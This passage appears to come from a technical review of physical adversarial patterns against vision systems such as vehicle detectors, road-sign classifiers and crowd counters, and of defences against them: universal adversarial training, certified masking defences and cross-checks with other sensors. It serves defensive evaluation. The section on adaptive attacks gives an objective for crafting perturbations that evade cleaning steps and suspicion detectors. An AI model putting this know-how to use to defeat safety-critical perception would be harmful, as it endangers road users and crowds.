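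Reporting only the average fall in confidence has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show whether a system would still report the car. If a detector gives an unmarked car a confidence of 0.95, Woo and Lee's weakest physical result would lower it to about 0.71, and many systems would still report the car. Their strongest result would lower it to 0.19, and most systems would miss the car.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and snow while computing their patterns and concluded that this did not help, because the resulting patterns lowered the detector's confidence less in all six comparisons. But those patterns also gave a lower average precision in all six, which makes them stronger attacks by that measure.

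Success rates also depend on which objects the researchers include. One segmentation model failed on 77% of the vehicles with the decal, counting only those it had found without the decal, which were 27% of the total. Another segmentation model found the car well enough in only 5 of the 24 unmarked photographs. The researchers gave no physical success rate for that model because a rate of zero would have wrongly implied that it had resisted the attack.

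#### Missing blank patches

Any large object on a car can confuse a detector. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the roof pattern reduced average precision from 56 to 6, but a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20. By this measure, the random pattern accounts for more than two-thirds of the drop. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns. They report no physical results for a random or blank patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect in the street came from the computed pattern.

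The decal study shows how much a control can matter. In simulation, the decal hid 5.3% of vehicles from one detector, while an ordinary cargo marking of the same size hid 4.9%. On a segmentation model that takes text prompts, the rates were 43% and 33%. Bagley and colleagues included a blank screen and random noise as controls in their physical tests. A control matters less when the attacker needs one particular label, as in the photographs by Yuan and Zhang, because a blank patch would rarely produce that label by chance.

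#### Selected and repeated frames

AdvAD reports that its printed patches "consistently" achieved high success rates in real scenes. The paper supports this with pictures of successful attacks but gives no success rate or number of trials, so a reader cannot tell how many attempts failed.

Large frame counts can also be misleading. Woo and Lee's 7,351 frames, recorded at 25 frames per second, amount to less than five minutes of video. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so they add much less evidence than the same number of separate trials would, and the sample is better described as three cars at two sites.

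Results can also change sharply between positions. Bagley and colleagues found large, irregular jumps in the detector's confidence as they changed the distance. With real people, their patterns failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. In the decal test, the detector's confidence fell by an average of 0.024 over the 21 pairs, mostly because of one camera pose, where it fell by 0.150. Without that pose, the average fall was 0.003.

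## How can an operator detect or withstand a fixed physical perturbation?

A pattern that has to work on every passing car is visible to all their cameras, so an operator can collect many recordings of it. Averaging the recordings makes a fixed change stand out. Suppose the speed at a road sensor at 11 a.m. varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 mph, and an attacker subtracts 10 mph every day. On any one day, the drop is barely larger than normal variation. Over 16 days, the uncertainty in the average falls to 8/√16 = 2 mph, and the drop is five times that. An engineer can then inspect the sensor. Similarly, an operator who finds a suspicious poster can search other footage for it and take it down.

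These advantages last only until the attacker computes another pattern. One network can have many universal perturbations that barely resemble each other, so searching for one of them would hardly help detect the others. A lasting defence has to work against patterns the operator has never seen.

### Retraining the model

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first test of whether a network can learn to resist universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations for the VGG-F network, added a randomly chosen one to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network, the rate rose to 80.0%.

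The survey by Zhang and colleagues attributes the small gain to the fixed pool of perturbations. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack changes as the model changes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, brought this feature to universal attacks:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

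All $N$ training images share one perturbation, $\delta$. Computing it from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long, so the method keeps $\delta$ throughout training and updates it. For each batch of images, it adjusts the weights to withstand the current $\delta$, then moves $\delta$ one FGSM step in the direction that raises the error. This doubles the computation needed for training. A more efficient version obtains both updates from one calculation and adds almost no computation.

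The researchers then computed new universal perturbations against the trained networks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images with ten labels.

| Network and images | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Normal | 56.4% | 3.9% |
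| AlexNet, ImageNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Universal, cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

This is far better than retraining on a fixed pool, but it protects against only a narrow range of attacks. One of these networks was right only 17.2% of the time when PGD computed a separate perturbation for each image. The training also covered only pixel changes of at most 8 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a printed sticker can change a pixel by much more.

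Another early approach left the classifier unchanged and cleaned each image before classification. In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian proposed a "perturbation rectifying network" that tries to remove a universal perturbation from the image. They trained it on perturbations computed for the classifier it protected. Shafahi and colleagues point out that attackers who know about such a cleaning step can easily get round it, although the evidence they cite concerns perturbations made for single images.

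*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) presents a more recent method that does not need a supply of universal perturbations. The paper reports that a universal perturbation makes activity in a network's deeper layers unusually concentrated in a few units, which fits the idea that the perturbation acts as the signal and the photograph as noise. The method alters clean images to produce the same concentration, then trains the network to label them correctly. It needs at most 5% of the original training data and took 19 minutes on average.

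Across seven networks, the repair cut the share of images that the attack pushed to its chosen label from 79.4% to 2.8%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. VGG19 did worst, labelling only 43% of attacked images correctly after the repair. An operator should check that figures like these come from perturbations recomputed after the repair, because a network can resist old perturbations and still be vulnerable to new ones.

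### Two rounds of masking

Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no pattern of a certain size can change the answer. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do this by covering parts of the image. A mask that hides the whole patch removes the attacker's influence, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser therefore uses a grid of overlapping masks, usually 36, that are large enough for at least one of them to hide the patch wherever it lies:

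1. Apply each mask to the image in turn and classify the 36 masked copies.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one. Leave its mask in place, add each of the 36 masks on top, and classify the results.
4. If all these two-mask copies have the same label as the one-mask copy, return that label. Otherwise, discard it.
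5. If no label survives, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". The classifier still gives that label to 34 of the 36 masked copies. Mask 8 hides the sticker, so the classifier labels that copy "stop". Mask 20 leaves the sticker visible, and the attacker has designed the sticker so that the classifier labels that copy "yield". PatchCleanser then adds each mask in turn to these two copies. With mask 8 in place, the sticker stays hidden wherever the second mask goes, so the label is always "stop" and PatchCleanser returns "stop". With mask 20 in place, adding mask 8 hides the sticker and changes the label from "yield" to "stop", so PatchCleanser discards "yield".

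The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, a wrong label can never be unanimous in the first round or survive the second, because one mask in each round hides the patch. A right label in the minority always survives the second round, so the defence returns the right label whatever the patch looks like.

### What the certificate guarantees

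On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean photographs correctly, close to the 84.8% for the same network without the defence. For 62.1% of the photographs, no square patch covering up to 2% of the image can cause a wrong answer, even if the attacker knows the network's weights and the defence. This guarantee also covers universal patches, though an attacker who must use one patch for every image will probably do less damage than it allows for.

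The guarantee depends on the size and number of patches, and an operator who prepares for one patch has no guarantee against two. The certified share was 20.5% with a patch covering a quarter of the image. In a smaller test on 500 photographs, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each.

Speed is another limit. The most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of photographs. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames, or classifying the masked copies in parallel.

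#### Road signs

Until recently, this guarantee covered very few images of road signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to the German dataset with 43 labels. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With one of these classifiers, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

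The researchers then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, placed more often near the centre. For the better classifier, this raised the certified share to 60.0% but lowered defended accuracy on clean signs from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The certificate covers one square patch that takes up 2.4% of the image. On a 76 cm sign that fills the image, this is a sticker about 12 cm wide, with less than a quarter of the area of the smaller patches in the REAP benchmark. All the patches were digital. The defence also protects only the classifier, so it cannot help if a pattern stops the detector from finding the sign. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one image several labels, but a crowd count or a traffic forecast would need a different kind of guarantee.

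#### Current figures

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest certified figure on ImageNet and uses one round of masking instead of two. Its masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the right answer. An attacker might be able to defeat the vote. Suppose six masks hide the patch and the classifier labels those copies "stop". If the attacker designs the patch so that one more copy is also labelled "stop", the label appears seven times, the rule about six no longer applies, and the attacker's label wins by majority. The single round does not necessarily save computation either. By the paper's formula, a patch covering 2% of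 the image requires 1,176 masked copies, compared with 36 in PatchCleanser's first round.

| Defence | Images | Patch size | Accuracy, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training (2023) | ImageNet | 2% | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5%, proof incomplete |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | German road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
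| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | German road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

These percentages describe test images whose correct labels are known, so they can't establish whether a car has classified the sign in front of it correctly. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual check can never certify an image on which a patch has already fooled the classifier. The check requires all the labels to agree, but one mask hides the patch and restores the right label, so they disagree. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but it cannot prove the label is right.

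MRCert applies up to four masks to an image to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. On photographs where a patch covering 2% of the image had fooled the classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of them. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

### Checking against other sources

An operator can also compare a reading with information the attacker does not control. This works against patterns of any size, but it can reject real events that are unusual.

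| Comparison | Attack it could stop | Real event it might reject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of road signs | A poster that a car reads as a sign, or stickers that hide a permanent sign | A temporary limit at roadworks | No test on cars; fake signs worked on two production cars, which may not have used a map |
| Second type of sensor | A printed pattern that hides a person or car from a camera | A pedestrian whom only one sensor detects, if both must agree | No road test; in simulation, a roof object hid cars from lidar |
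| Neighbouring road detectors | A false speed at one detector | A crash that stops traffic suddenly | Recorded data only, as with VetTraffic |
| Counts from similar days | A false crowd on an ordinary day | A festival, an evacuation or a dangerous crush | No test against an attack |

In the map check, how the car responds to a mismatch matters as much as detecting it. If the camera reports a limit of 5 km/h on a road where the map gives 50, a car that always trusts the map will ignore lower limits at real roadworks, while one that always takes the lower limit will brake for an adversarial poster. Showing both limits to a human driver avoids both mistakes, but this isn't possible in a driverless car.

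A second sensor helps only when it measures the property under attack. Lidar can detect a pedestrian whose jacket confuses the camera, but it cannot read a sign. For a crowd, an operator could compare the camera's count with the count from ticket gates, which a poster does not affect.

Historical counts are the hardest to use for public safety. A crowd forecast is most valuable on a night like that of the Shanghai crush, when counts are far from normal, so a rule that discards extreme counts would also discard the warning. A patient attacker could also keep up a false pattern until it becomes part of the history.

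The closest thing to field evidence is the handcart of phones in Berlin, which created a false traffic jam that cleared when a real car drove past. But this is an anecdote about one service, and on an empty street there would have been no car to provide conflicting data.

### Attacks that account for the defence

An attacker who discovers a defence can include it in the calculation. If $g$ is a step that cleans the input and $s$ is a detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for one perturbation that solves

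$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i L\big(f(g(x_i+\delta)),\, y_i\big) - \lambda\, s(x_i+\delta)$$

The first term rewards errors that remain after cleaning, and the second penalises perturbations that raise suspicion. If the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of the defence or use a search that needs only the system's outputs. Researchers call an attack designed around a known defence an adaptive attack. Testing without adaptive attacks measures the defence only against attackers who do not know it exists.

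CaV-detect, the crowd-flow detector, stopped every standard attack but accepted most attacks adapted to it. Patch defences have had similar trouble. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments that found weaknesses in two early patch defences, one by Hayes (2018) and one by Naseer and colleagues (2019). Neither defence came with a proof.

In the road-sign study, Saxena and colleagues computed patches against the classifier alone, without the defence, and the defended system still labelled 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly. A better attack with patches of the same size could lower that figure, but not below the certified 60.0%.

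### Judging a claim of robustness

An operator can't interpret the percentage a supplier reports for a defence without knowing what the attacker was allowed to do. A certificate for a 12 cm sticker, for example, doesn't cover a poster. If the defence has no certificate, the supplier should finalise it and then have someone else who knows exactly how it works compute new patterns against it. Some of those patterns should be printed and photographed with the operator's own cameras, alongside blank prints of the same size. The results should be in units that matter to the operator, such as missed stop signs or the error in a crowd count.

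False alarms deserve as much attention as missed attacks. A network of 325 road detectors that reports every five minutes produces 93,600 readings a day, so a check that wrongly flags one reading in a thousand would raise about 94 false alarms daily. Staff would soon ignore them. Testing on an ordinary week would not reveal the more serious mistakes, because crashes, storms and festivals are rare, so the operator needs to run the check on records of those days. The operator also needs to know whether the check only raises an alarm or also replaces the reading, because a mistaken replacement during a real crash would remove the crash from the forecast.
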